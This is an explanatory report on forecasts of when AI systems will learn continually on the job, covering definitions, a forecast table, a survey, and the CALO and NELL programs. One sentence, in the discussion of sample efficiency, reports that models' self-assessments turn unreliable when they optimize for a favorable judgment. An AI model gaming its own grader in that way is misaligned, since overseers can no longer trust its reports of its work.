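# Forecasts of when AI systems will learn continually on the job

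## What it means for an AI system to learn on the job

Continual learning is lasting improvement that a system gains from experience while in use, without losing abilities it already had. People learn this way in almost any job, but most AI models stay as they were at release until a successor replaces them some months later. Developers, forecasters and academic researchers disagree about when this will change, with dates from 2026 to the late 2030s. Much of the disagreement arises because they define the change differently.

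Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described a demanding version of learning on the job in a June 2025 essay. He imagined hiring an AI as a video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, his channel and what works for his audience as deeply as a human editor would. His human editors gained that understanding by noticing many small things, thinking about what excited him and their viewers, and changing how they worked. Nobody built them a practice course for each subtask. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job this way by 2032.

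A language model's six months would look different. Patel sometimes wrote essays with a model, passage by passage. Its first few suggestions would be bad, but later ones improved after he rewrote these himself and showed the model his changes. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. Some products now keep notes from one session to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still begins every session with a fresh context, but it loads instructions written by the user and notes the model has written for itself from the user's corrections. An AI video editor built the same way would start each day with a document about Patel's taste. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether such a document can replace six months of practice.

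### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software runs the model on large amounts of text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A later stage usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights normally stay fixed during deployment, the period after release when people use the model, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that this protects the model. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users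 could easily make the model racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training.

The text in a model's context window does change during use. The window's size is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. A model can adapt to the text in its window while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel's co-author learned this way when its later paragraphs improved on its first.

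In-context learning is quick, partly because the model keeps so much information about each token. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel calculates that the working memory of Llama 3 70B, an open model, grows by 320 kilobytes with every token in context, while its weights can store only 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Long contexts therefore take a lot of memory, and video fills them quickly. An hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so an editor who watched two hours of footage a day would fill Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window daily.

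Memory scaffolding is software around the model that saves notes, skills or records of past sessions and later adds the relevant ones to the model's context. The model's weights do not change. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

Developers could in principle keep training a model on what happens at work. One obstacle is sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as humans during training, and a single job generates few examples. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the gap is one of degree. On his account, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, by looking at the result or hearing from a colleague, and then learn a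 lot from that one event. He argued that reinforcement learning could do the same, but that current models do it worse because they learn less from each update and because their judgments of their own work tend to become unreliable once they start optimizing for a favorable judgment.

The other problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training causes a severe loss of earlier abilities. Researchers documented the problem in 1989. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that neural networks tend to forget "quickly and drastically" when they learn something new. The same weights serve many skills, so the adjustments that store a new skill disturb the old ones. Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, or by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. According to the publication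 *Transformer*, which compares these added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, they work well for small changes but badly for teaching a model a very different subject.

### One formula for every kind of update

All of these arrangements fit a single rule. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark made of linked professional assignments, write it as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

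Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for whatever the system stores outside them, and $e$ for the experience available to it, such as records of past actions, corrections and scores. The procedure $U$ updates $\theta$, $s$, or both, and $n$ counts the updates. If the weights are frozen, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$, and anything the system learns must be stored in $s$.

Most current agents work with frozen weights. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), for example, an agent retrieves a written skill that fits the task, carries it out, and rewrites the skill based on the outcome. Its behavior changes because its instructions change, even though its weights stay the same. A few experimental systems also update the weights. *SIA* (2026) revises an open model's weights along with the code around it.

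If the video editor has a much longer context, its weights still don't change, and $s$ is the growing transcript of everything that has happened on the job. Patel's 2026 essay describes the optimists' reasoning that if an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months will fit in the context window. Under the rule, this is learning for as long as the transcript survives, because deleting it returns $s$ to its starting state.

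A notes file also leaves the weights unchanged, but now $s$ is a selection, and someone (usually the model) has to decide what to write down. Anthropic advises users to keep each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files take up context and the model follows them less well. The selection can leave out too much or keep too much. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note where it was irrelevant. Patel also has a more basic objection, that some skills can't be put into words at all. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would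 learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Nightly fine-tuning trains the model a little further on each day's work, so the editor that starts up in the morning has different weights $\theta$. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described a version of this in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, in which developers add an extra training run every week, then every day, with more and more of the data coming from real jobs. Stored state matters here too, since the procedure has to keep the day's records somewhere and may need old examples to rehearse. A bad update is also harder to undo than a bad note in memory, which an operator can correct or delete without retraining anything. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore reserves weight updates for stable patterns and accompanies them with tests for lost abilities.

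Releasing a new model every few months changes $\theta$ far more, but whether that involves any learning on the job depends on $e$. If the developer trained the successor only on fresh text, code and practice tasks, nothing from Patel's studio went into the update, and his editor improved the way a firm improves by hiring somebody better. If the training data included records of deployed work, some learning on the job took place, though slowly and with everyone's experience blended together. In either case, the notes file can carry over, so the new model would begin by reading what its predecessor wrote.

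### When an update counts as learning

A program that fills its memory with useless data satisfies the formula, so a working definition of an effective continual learner adds three conditions: the system undergoes persistent updates during deployment, it gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently through them, and it does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

Each condition is a matter of degree. An update has to persist only as long as it is useful. A transcript used for a three-month project only has to last until the project ends, but a system should remember Patel's dislike of a certain kind of joke across projects. Efficiency has no natural cut-off, and whether a system learns efficiently depends on which resource is measured, such as examples, computing power or a supervisor's patience.

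Forgetting is the least clear-cut of the three, since people do it all the time. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) derives how much forgetting is acceptable from a single objective, which is to maximize the agent's average reward over an unlimited future with limited computation. An agent with this objective doesn't need to remember everything, and losing information that will never come up again is not catastrophic. A video editor, for example, can safely forget the menus of a program that the channel has abandoned. Agents with frozen weights can still have problems with retention. As an agent's memory store grows, it may retrieve the wrong items or apply lessons from one kind of task where they do harm. For that reason, *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents with frozen weights, measures retention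 directly rather than assuming it.

Older academic criteria were stricter. The organizers of the 2018 *Continual Learning* workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, wanted a system of fixed size that could remember a limited amount of experience but had no direct access to its past tasks. An agent with a growing archive of old sessions doesn't meet these criteria, because its size isn't fixed and it can look up its past tasks directly.

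Writers today also disagree about which part of a system must change when it learns. In a 2026 essay, Patel uses "continual learning" to mean that deployment updates the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues accept a change in the weights, the stored state, or both. An agent that gets steadily better by revising its notes is therefore a continual learner only by Zhao and colleagues' definition. A forecast that continual learning will arrive in a given year could come true under one definition and fail under the other.

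### Three thresholds

One way around this is to grade systems by results and leave the mechanism open.

Threshold A is a product that retains something useful from one session to the next. This is a low threshold, and Claude Code already meets it by keeping notes, so a forecast of A alone would already have come true.

Threshold B is reliable improvement with practice across many kinds of work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives a sense of how far this is from threshold A by describing four gates a stored lesson must pass: it must survive in memory, the agent must be able to reach it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the outcome. A product can look impressive at the second gate, but threshold B requires passing the fourth repeatedly. According to the paper, current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Researchers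 can test for this improvement by running the same system with its memory intact and again with its memory reset, then comparing the results. One way to score the comparison is normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that retained experience delivers.

In threshold B, breadth matters as much as reliability. AI companies already train many skills into their models before release, and a supply chain of firms builds practice environments for tasks such as web browsing and financial modeling in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects that jobs require judgment and context that differ from person to person and from day to day, so no set of pre-trained skills will cover them. A system that improves only at tasks its developers prepared for would not meet this objection.

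Threshold C is human-level on-the-job learning, meaning that an AI system can pick up any white-collar job as quickly and as well as a human hire. It extends Patel's video editor example to all white-collar work. The system's weights don't have to change. A frozen model would pass if it could hold six months of work in context and use it as well as a person uses six months of experience.

The thresholds rank how well a system learns. Zhao and colleagues separately rank systems, in five tiers, by how much the agent controls its own learning. The two rankings can differ, since an agent might decide everything about its own learning and still learn badly. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the agent keeps and how it reuses it. In the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within one family of tasks. In the third, it carries the process into unfamiliar fields without people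 designing a new procedure for each. Agents in the fourth tier design their own research, and those in the fifth choose their own problems. Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are in the lowest tier, with signs of the second.

### Hard cases

Suppose a coding agent wrote a program last week. Today it reads the files and extends the program in much less time than starting over would have taken. Zhao and colleagues treat a record in an application as part of the environment, and a summary that the system retrieves into its own context as part of $s$. The old code is therefore part of the environment, and a different company's agent would gain about as much from reading it. The agent has not passed even threshold A by this route, because what carried over was stored on the user's disk as part of the program. If the agent had left comments in the code about which approaches failed and why, those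 would be notes to itself and would count towards A. Evidence for B would have to come from the next project, where the agent can't read the old files.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that is given an environment but no tasks, demonstrations or rewards from outside. Eko learns by writing notes to itself, and removing a written technique removes the matching skill. Eko still had the skill while the note existed, and the three-part definition doesn't specify where a skill must be stored. Eko therefore meets A. It also seems to show the kind of improvement that B requires, though B requires it across many kinds of work.

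A model can update its weights from deployment and still reach only threshold A, as Cursor Tab does in a narrow line of work. Cursor Tab suggests edits to programmers and keeps training on which ones they accept, from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel's 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. These updates meet Patel's own definition because they come from deployment and go into the weights. But they all serve one objective for all users at once, and the model learns nothing specific to one user's company.

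The hardest case to classify is a model that can learn any job a person can but needs a thousand times as much practice. In programming, a developer can copy a task a thousand times and have a thousand copies of the model attempt it. Video editing for Patel is harder to practice. If a human editor cuts two videos a week, that is about fifty in six months, so the model would need Patel's reactions to about 50,000. The model fails threshold C because it can't get enough practice in jobs where feedback is scarce. It might still reach B if enough kinds of work offered plentiful practice.

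What counts as practice is open to argument. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program. Given two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had the same two hours, but it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. It is therefore the faster learner if only real play counts, though it has had far more practice than the human if simulated games are included. For threshold C, the sensible measure is real experience and calendar time, because an employer has to supply both. An AI editor that rehearsed a thousand imaginary cuts overnight and was better by morning would be learning fast enough, provided its simulated Patel resembled the real one.

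## Who has predicted what, and for when

The forecasts below run from 2026 to the mid-2030s. The table sorts them by the three thresholds: A (useful memory between sessions), B (reliable improvement with practice) and C (human-level on-the-job learning). Several speakers gave a number of years instead of a date, so their dates in the table are counted from when they spoke. Few forecasters said exactly what would make their forecast come true, so some of the threshold letters are judgments about what they meant.

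| Speaker | Made | Forecast in short | Threshold | Predicted date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | mid-2025 | Less difficult than it seems | unclear | none | none |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Labs release something they call continual learning | A | 2026 | "probably" |
| Nathan Lambert, AI researcher | August 2025 | Memory features start to seem magical | A | by early 2027 | none |
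| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | February 2026 | Skills and context will do | B | clear within 2026 | none |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" | B, perhaps C | 2026 | "probably" |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario | April 2025 | Leading company updates its model's weights daily | B | early 2027 | none |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | One model learns on the job | B, perhaps C | by early 2027 or early 2028 | "good chance" |
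| Seven safety researchers | 2026 | Continual learners in widespread use | B | within three years | below 50% for five of them |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Significant progress | B | 2030 | none |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | AI video editor equals a human one after six months | C, for one job | early 2027 to early 2029 | about 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Flexible learning on the job | C | end of 2028 | 50% |
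| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job like a human | C | 2032 | 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | C | 2031 to 2036 | "may" |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | Agents' main flaws fixed, including this one | C | about 2035 | none |

### Anthropic's short dates

In mid-2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer dates the remark to August, and gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, to July. Amodei did not predict a year or describe the evidence.

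In December 2025, Douglas, a researcher at the company, said continual learning would "probably" get solved in a satisfying way in 2026. According to gu-log, he was speaking on the podcast No Priors, which released *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025) on 19 December. Transformer and gu-log both leave out the "probably", which makes him sound surer than he was.

He didn't define "satisfying". He also predicted that in 2026 other knowledge workers would go through what software engineers had just been through, and that the first robots would go into homes for testing. Neither requires a system that can learn any job the way a new hire does, so B seems the better reading, though the word "solved" gives some support to C.

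Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, when he spoke to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said Anthropic was working on the research problem of getting a single model to learn on the job, and that there was a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He gave a separate forecast when Patel, who has his own video editors, asked when Patel himself would have no preference between a human editor and an AI if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to two years, widened that to one to three, and called it a hunch at about 50/50. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95% or 99%.

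The AI editor Amodei described would do little learning of the kind Patel had in mind. It would work from Patel's earlier interviews, his edit history, online comments about the show, and answers to questions it asked him and his staff. Amodei's main worry was whether models could operate a computer reliably enough. Threshold C is based on results, so this system would pass for video editing if its cuts were as good as a human editor's. But Amodei was talking about one job, while Patel's 2032 forecast covers all white-collar work and so depends on when AI can learn the hardest job.

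Amodei also placed less importance on continual learning than Patel does. He argued that broad training and in-context learning are already enough to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, and may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", with continual learning adding to those gains.

### Patel's dates, and Kokotajlo's

Patel's original forecast appeared in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on 2 June 2025. Besides giving even odds of AI learning on the job by 2032, he set a date of 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. The four-year gap roughly shows how much harder he thought learning was than using a computer. He called his distributions "super wide". He expected the yearly chance of human-level AI to fall sharply after 2030, because he didn't think developers could keep raising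 the computing power of their largest training runs more than fourfold a year. If the advances came later than he forecast, he wrote, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

On 2 December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 could be very powerful, and which developers have kept improving since without anybody announcing that they had solved it. By 2030, Patel expected the labs to have made significant progress on continual learning and to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but not to have automated all knowledge work. Counted from 2026, "five to ten years" puts C between 2031 and 2036. The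 middle of that range is a year or two later than his June median, a small change given how wide his distributions were.

Patel's next essay on the subject, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), published on 7 August, gives no date for the arrival of continual learning. He assumes it will arrive and works out what would follow for regulation, safety research and the AI business. He comes closest to a timeline when he warns lawmakers that nobody knows what the technology will look like "even in a year".

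A month later Patel's podcast carried a first-person advertisement for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI. His team used it to suggest edits based on a file of his preferences and to pick out candidate clips. In June 2025 he had rated models five out of ten at jobs like finding clips. An advertisement is poor evidence that the suggestions were good, and a file of preferences only reaches threshold A. Patel still had human editors, but the agent was helping with the first stage of the job he had chosen as his test.

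Kokotajlo's date comes from a comment under the June 2025 essay. He noted that he and Patel more or less agreed about when an agent could do the taxes. Their one serious disagreement was about learning on the job. Kokotajlo gave even odds of that by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. *AI 2027*, the scenario he had led two months earlier, has the leading company updating its model's weights every day by early 2027. That date belongs to one detailed story and is not his median forecast. By June he had already moved his median for an explosion in AI capability a year later, to 2028.

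In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt gave no date, but he thought AI would probably automate AI research completely before it matched the best humans' sample efficiency in learning on the job. Matching the best humans is a higher bar than C, since most employees learn less efficiently than they do.

### A decade of work, or a year of better notes

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave one of the longest forecasts, in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 17 October 2025 under the title "AGI is still a decade away". He said that current agents weren't intelligent enough, were weak with anything other than text, couldn't operate a computer and couldn't learn continually, and that fixing all of this would take about a decade. Continual learning is only one of these problems, so it could arrive well before 2035 without contradicting his forecast. According to Transformer, he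 has also guessed that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, but nobody has a good way to convert a number of papers into a number of years.

In February 2026, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, predicted that written skills and context would be enough for continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had made a similar forecast in August 2025. He denied that language models would learn the way people do, but thought the models of the next 18 months would make existing memory features start to seem magical. Neither forecast depends on developers changing a model's weights after release.

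Other writers have discussed timing without naming a year. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the research conference CoLLAS, raises the possibility that continual learners will be widely deployed "soon". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume, if recent techniques work at larger scale.

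### Forecasts about something else

On 11 September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together three researchers from smaller AI companies: John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI helping to build better AI. At the end of the discussion the guests gave dates, which the journalist 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) collected in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

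Patel first asked when an AI remote worker would be able to carry out a complex project over a month and work smoothly with colleagues. O'Neill predicted about a year if the worker could use its tools through code, and about two if it had to click through a browser. Schulman also predicted about a year, for a version that would be good at some things and less good at others. Millidge predicted three years, because real jobs contain so many odd little tasks. These forecasts range from September 2027 to September 2029.

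These forecasts of a competent remote worker should not be read as forecasts of threshold C, because O'Neill expects such a worker years before AI learns well. He gave five to ten years for AI that beats top human experts at all cognitive work, explaining that too many tasks depend on continual learning and on pulling together very long contexts, where current systems fall short. A remote worker could do a month-long project without carrying anything over to the next one, since the whole project might fit into a context window. For beating the experts, Schulman gave three to four years and Millidge about five, with some neglected fields taking longer.

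According to Zhang, the three also expected the interval between model releases to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would regard continual learning as truly solved. This definition is based on how often models are released, but even hourly updates would involve learning on the job only if they drew on the work of deployed models.

Millidge was asked what technical reasons could explain a lack of superintelligence in 2036. He said continual learning might still be unsolved, and models might excel at whatever developers can put into a benchmark but generalize poorly beyond it, though he thought this unlikely.

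### What sorting by threshold removes

If we use the midpoint of each range in the table, the dated forecasts run from 2026 to 2035, and those for threshold B run from 2026 to 2030. Separating the forecasts by threshold removes some of the most prominent disagreements. Patel himself expected labs to release a form of continual learning in 2026, so he and Mowshowitz could both be right. He and Douglas could also both be right if "satisfying" means B.

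Sorting narrows the range much less for threshold C, where the midpoints still run from 2028 to 2035. Differences in scope again explain part of the remaining gap. Karpathy's date is for fixing several flaws together, and without it the range ends around 2033 or 2034. Amodei's is for a single job, and he might well have named a later year for every job. Kokotajlo and Patel were answering the same question in the same month and still differed by about four years, a gap that no choice of definition would remove.

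Four years may sound like more than it is. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the chance of reaching the threshold stays the same each year until somebody reaches it. If the median is $m$ years away, the probability of getting there within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

In June 2025, Patel's median forecast for human-level learning on the job was about seven years away, and Kokotajlo's was about three and a half. If the chance of it arriving in a given year, assuming it had not arrived already, were constant, Patel would have given 29% by the end of 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. By 2032, Kokotajlo would have given 75%, compared with Patel's 50%. Their true numbers would differ somewhat, because Kokotajlo expects the rate to accelerate and Patel expects it to drop after 2030. Using the constant rate as an approximation, if 2028 ended without human-level learning on the job,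 that would favor Patel's forecast over Kokotajlo's by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

The same formula can be used to check Amodei's two figures for the video editor against each other. A median of two years implies a 97% chance within ten years, and a median of three implies 90%, so his 95% to 99% fits the shorter end of his guess. It fits less well with the 90% he gave earlier in the interview for the country of geniuses within ten years, because he had tied the editor to the geniuses' arrival. He gave these numbers in conversation, and they are too rough to analyze much further.

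### The 2026 survey

AI safety researchers who answered the same question in a small 2026 survey still disagreed considerably. The people who ran the survey, who were writing a series of posts on continual learning in AI agents, described it as fairly low-effort. Ten people replied, and one did not want their answers presented. Five gave their names: a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems; a staff member at Redwood Research, a safety organization; two doctoral students; and an undergraduate with a research fellowship at Redwood.

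The survey defined a continual learner by nearly the same three conditions as the working definition above. Seven people estimated the chance that such agents would be in widespread use within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. Six people estimated the chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Four put the chance above 50%, and three of those put it above 70%. The highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart on each of the survey's three forecasting questions.

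Even in a random sample of seven safety researchers, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 29% and 96%. This sample wasn't random, and the respondents had been reading the organizers' own arguments about continual learning as they answered. Few of them build these systems.

The comments are more useful than the averages. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes kept from wide deployment by cost, unreliability or security problems. Another expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years, or until 2036 to 2041, a range that extends past every date in the table. Someone else thought the definition was too loose to forecast. Two read it as requiring changes to the weights, which would rule out a model that writes skills for itself. Another suspected that AI companies might be much closer than the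 organizers imagined, because the companies' internal agents could already be sharing what they learn through code and skill files.

### What forecasters can see, and what they stand to gain

Amodei and Douglas can see experiments that nobody outside Anthropic can. Amodei referred to evidence in 2025 and to "a bunch of ideas" in 2026, but he gave almost no details beyond longer contexts. If his researchers had a prototype that improved with use, he would know, and a forecast of B within a year or two would have solid evidence behind it. That knowledge would help him less with C, because getting from a prototype to an employee who can learn any job depends on work nobody has done yet, and an insider has to guess how that will go much like everyone else.

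Amodei also has a commercial interest in customers and investors believing that the technology is close. Patel argued in his August 2026 essay that continual learning would give AI companies the customer lock-in they lack. At present, a programmer can start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. Once an agent has spent months learning how a firm works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the developer could charge more. However, Amodei told Patel that trillions in revenue could come without continual learning, which he would be unlikely to say if he were promoting it to raise money.

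Companies' spending is also weak evidence of when they expect continual learning. In December 2025 Patel argued that labs would not be paying for practice environments for spreadsheets and web browsers if they expected their models to pick up such skills on the job soon. Amodei answered two months later that Anthropic uses the environments to get models to generalize, as training on a wide range of internet text did for earlier models, and isn't trying to cover every skill. The spending fits both accounts, because the environments make this year's model better and a lab would want them whether continual learning was two years away or ten. Anthropic's caution in buying computing power is just as hard to interpret. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if he bought a trillion dollars' worth for 2027 and revenue growth then came a year late, but he attributed his uncertainty mostly to how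 fast customers would adopt the technology.

Outsiders have less to gain from predicting an early date, but they also have less information. Patel says he is not an AI researcher. He bases his forecast on published work, his podcast guests, and more than a hundred hours of trying to get models to help with the show. Some outsiders also have a commercial interest. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed started Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from the pair's algorithm. O'Neill's employer, Baseten, sells model training. Academics who have spent their careers on continual learning may be slow to accept that the problem has been solved by having models keep longer notes.

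The people closest to the work do not always give the shortest dates. In late 2025 researchers at Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some of a model's weights change quickly and others slowly, and many people online saw it as a breakthrough. When an investor asked how far it went towards solving continual learning, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu gave no date for human-level learning, but said it would require a system to gather its own training data from whatever happened to it, work out what problem it was facing, and learn from it without overwriting earlier lessons.

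## What earlier lifelong-learning programs promised and delivered

Researchers were trying to build software that learns on the job long before the forecasts above. In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding CALO, an office assistant meant to improve with use. In 2010 a Carnegie Mellon University group partly funded by DARPA started NELL, a program meant to read the web forever and get better at it every day. In 2017 DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines, which supported teams working on simulated vehicles, robots and game players. All three programs have ended, so forecasters can compare their results with their sponsors' goals.

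### CALO, an assistant for commanders

SRI International, a research institute in California, led CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) as part of DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an SRI page on the institute's past work, PAL was a five-year, $150 million program involving more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions.

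DARPA wanted its assistants to do much more than manage calendars. Its official description of the program, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, calls existing military software brittle because programmers had to prepare it for every contingency. An assistant that learned from experience would adapt without a programmer's help. Command centers needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers, and DARPA hoped that these assistants would make large staffs unnecessary. That would have required something close to threshold C, at least for the work of staff officers.

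DARPA also wanted the learning to happen "in the wild", which AFCEA, an association for people in military communications, explains as learning from exposure to the environment without programmers stepping in. This requirement made testing harder. An assistant might schedule meetings well only because its programmers had given it good scheduling rules, so a high score alone was no evidence of learning.

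RADAR, CALO's sister project within PAL, had a good way to separate what the system learned from what its programmers had built in. *The RADAR Test Methodology* sets out experiments with human subjects, and *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* compares three groups of them. One group used conventional office tools, another used RADAR with its learning switched off, and the third used RADAR with its learning switched on. Comparing the first two groups showed any benefit from the built-in features, and comparing the last two showed any benefit from learning, which did improve overall performance. Today's memory-reset tests of language-model agents work on the same principle. PAL's projects were evaluated every year.

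CALO's scheduling assistant, PTIME, was harder to evaluate. It had to learn one person's preferences over time, so its developers needed data from real use before they had a finished product. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems*, a 2009 conference paper about the experience, advises developers to plan early for evaluation and deployment, and to consider how an assistant affects people's existing tools and habits. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, a longer article on the same work, describes the same problem. Anyone testing Patel's video editor would face it too, since a six-month trial requires an AI editor good enough to keep for that long.

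In the program's third year, SRI worked with military personnel to identify parts of PAL they might use. The best-known product was a civilian one, Siri, which SRI created from its work on virtual assistants. Siri became a separate company in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. It carried out spoken requests such as setting a reminder, but did not gradually learn its owner's job.

PAL therefore showed in a controlled test that learning could help an assistant's users, but it produced something much more modest than its original aim, an assistant that replaces a commander's staff. Language-model agents have since come closer to that aim in a different way. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, gives them enough general knowledge to draft a plan or sort an inbox from the start. They mostly store what they later learn about a particular user in notes.

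### NELL, a program that read the web

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was meant to extract facts from web pages every day, and to do so more accurately than the day before. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which started with 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components looked for more examples. One learned the phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of" before the name of a city. Another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third classified noun phrases by their form, and the fourth inferred new facts from stored ones.

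A candidate fact entered the knowledge base if one component was more than 90% confident in it, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The components then retrained on the enlarged knowledge base and started again. Each cycle updated both the stored state $s$ and the trained parts of the system, which correspond to $\theta$ in the earlier notation.

After 67 days and 66 cycles, NELL had stored 242,453 facts. Human judges checked a random 100 from each third of the run.

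| Cycles | Facts added | Estimated share correct | Implied errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by as much as ten points, but a fall from 90% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance. NELL kept adding facts at almost the same rate while its errors per period nearly quadrupled.

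The decline happened partly because NELL found the easiest facts first, but also because some of its mistakes led to more mistakes. One component learned from "cookies", a correct example of a baked good, that whatever comes before "are enabled in" is a baked good. It therefore proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store in a browser. A second component also classified the phrase as a baked good, because it had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods. Carlson and colleagues had counted on the components making different mistakes, but these two made the same one. This version of NELL never removed a fact it had accepted, so "persistent cookies" became a training example of a baked good in the next cycle.

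Accuracy fell in some categories but not in others. All the sampled entries for record labels and chief executives were correct throughout the run. For card games, the share of sampled entries that were correct fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while casino spam raised the number of new entries in the final third to 2,472.

People had little part in this first run. They spent a few minutes at a time reviewing the inference rules NELL proposed, and approved 92% of them. Carlson and colleagues planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. Over roughly the first 800 cycles, people supplied 85,088 corrections, nearly all pointing out false entries. Project members made most of the corrections in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers made most of the later ones.

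By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million candidate facts, but only 3.81 million of them, about 3%, had high confidence scores. It had completed 1,064 cycles in seven and a half years, or about one every two and a half days. To test whether it had learned to read better, the developers retrained NELL on versions of its knowledge base from twelve points between 2010 and 2016 and hand-checked about 11,000 of the resulting predictions. Accuracy among the most confident predictions rose over the years.

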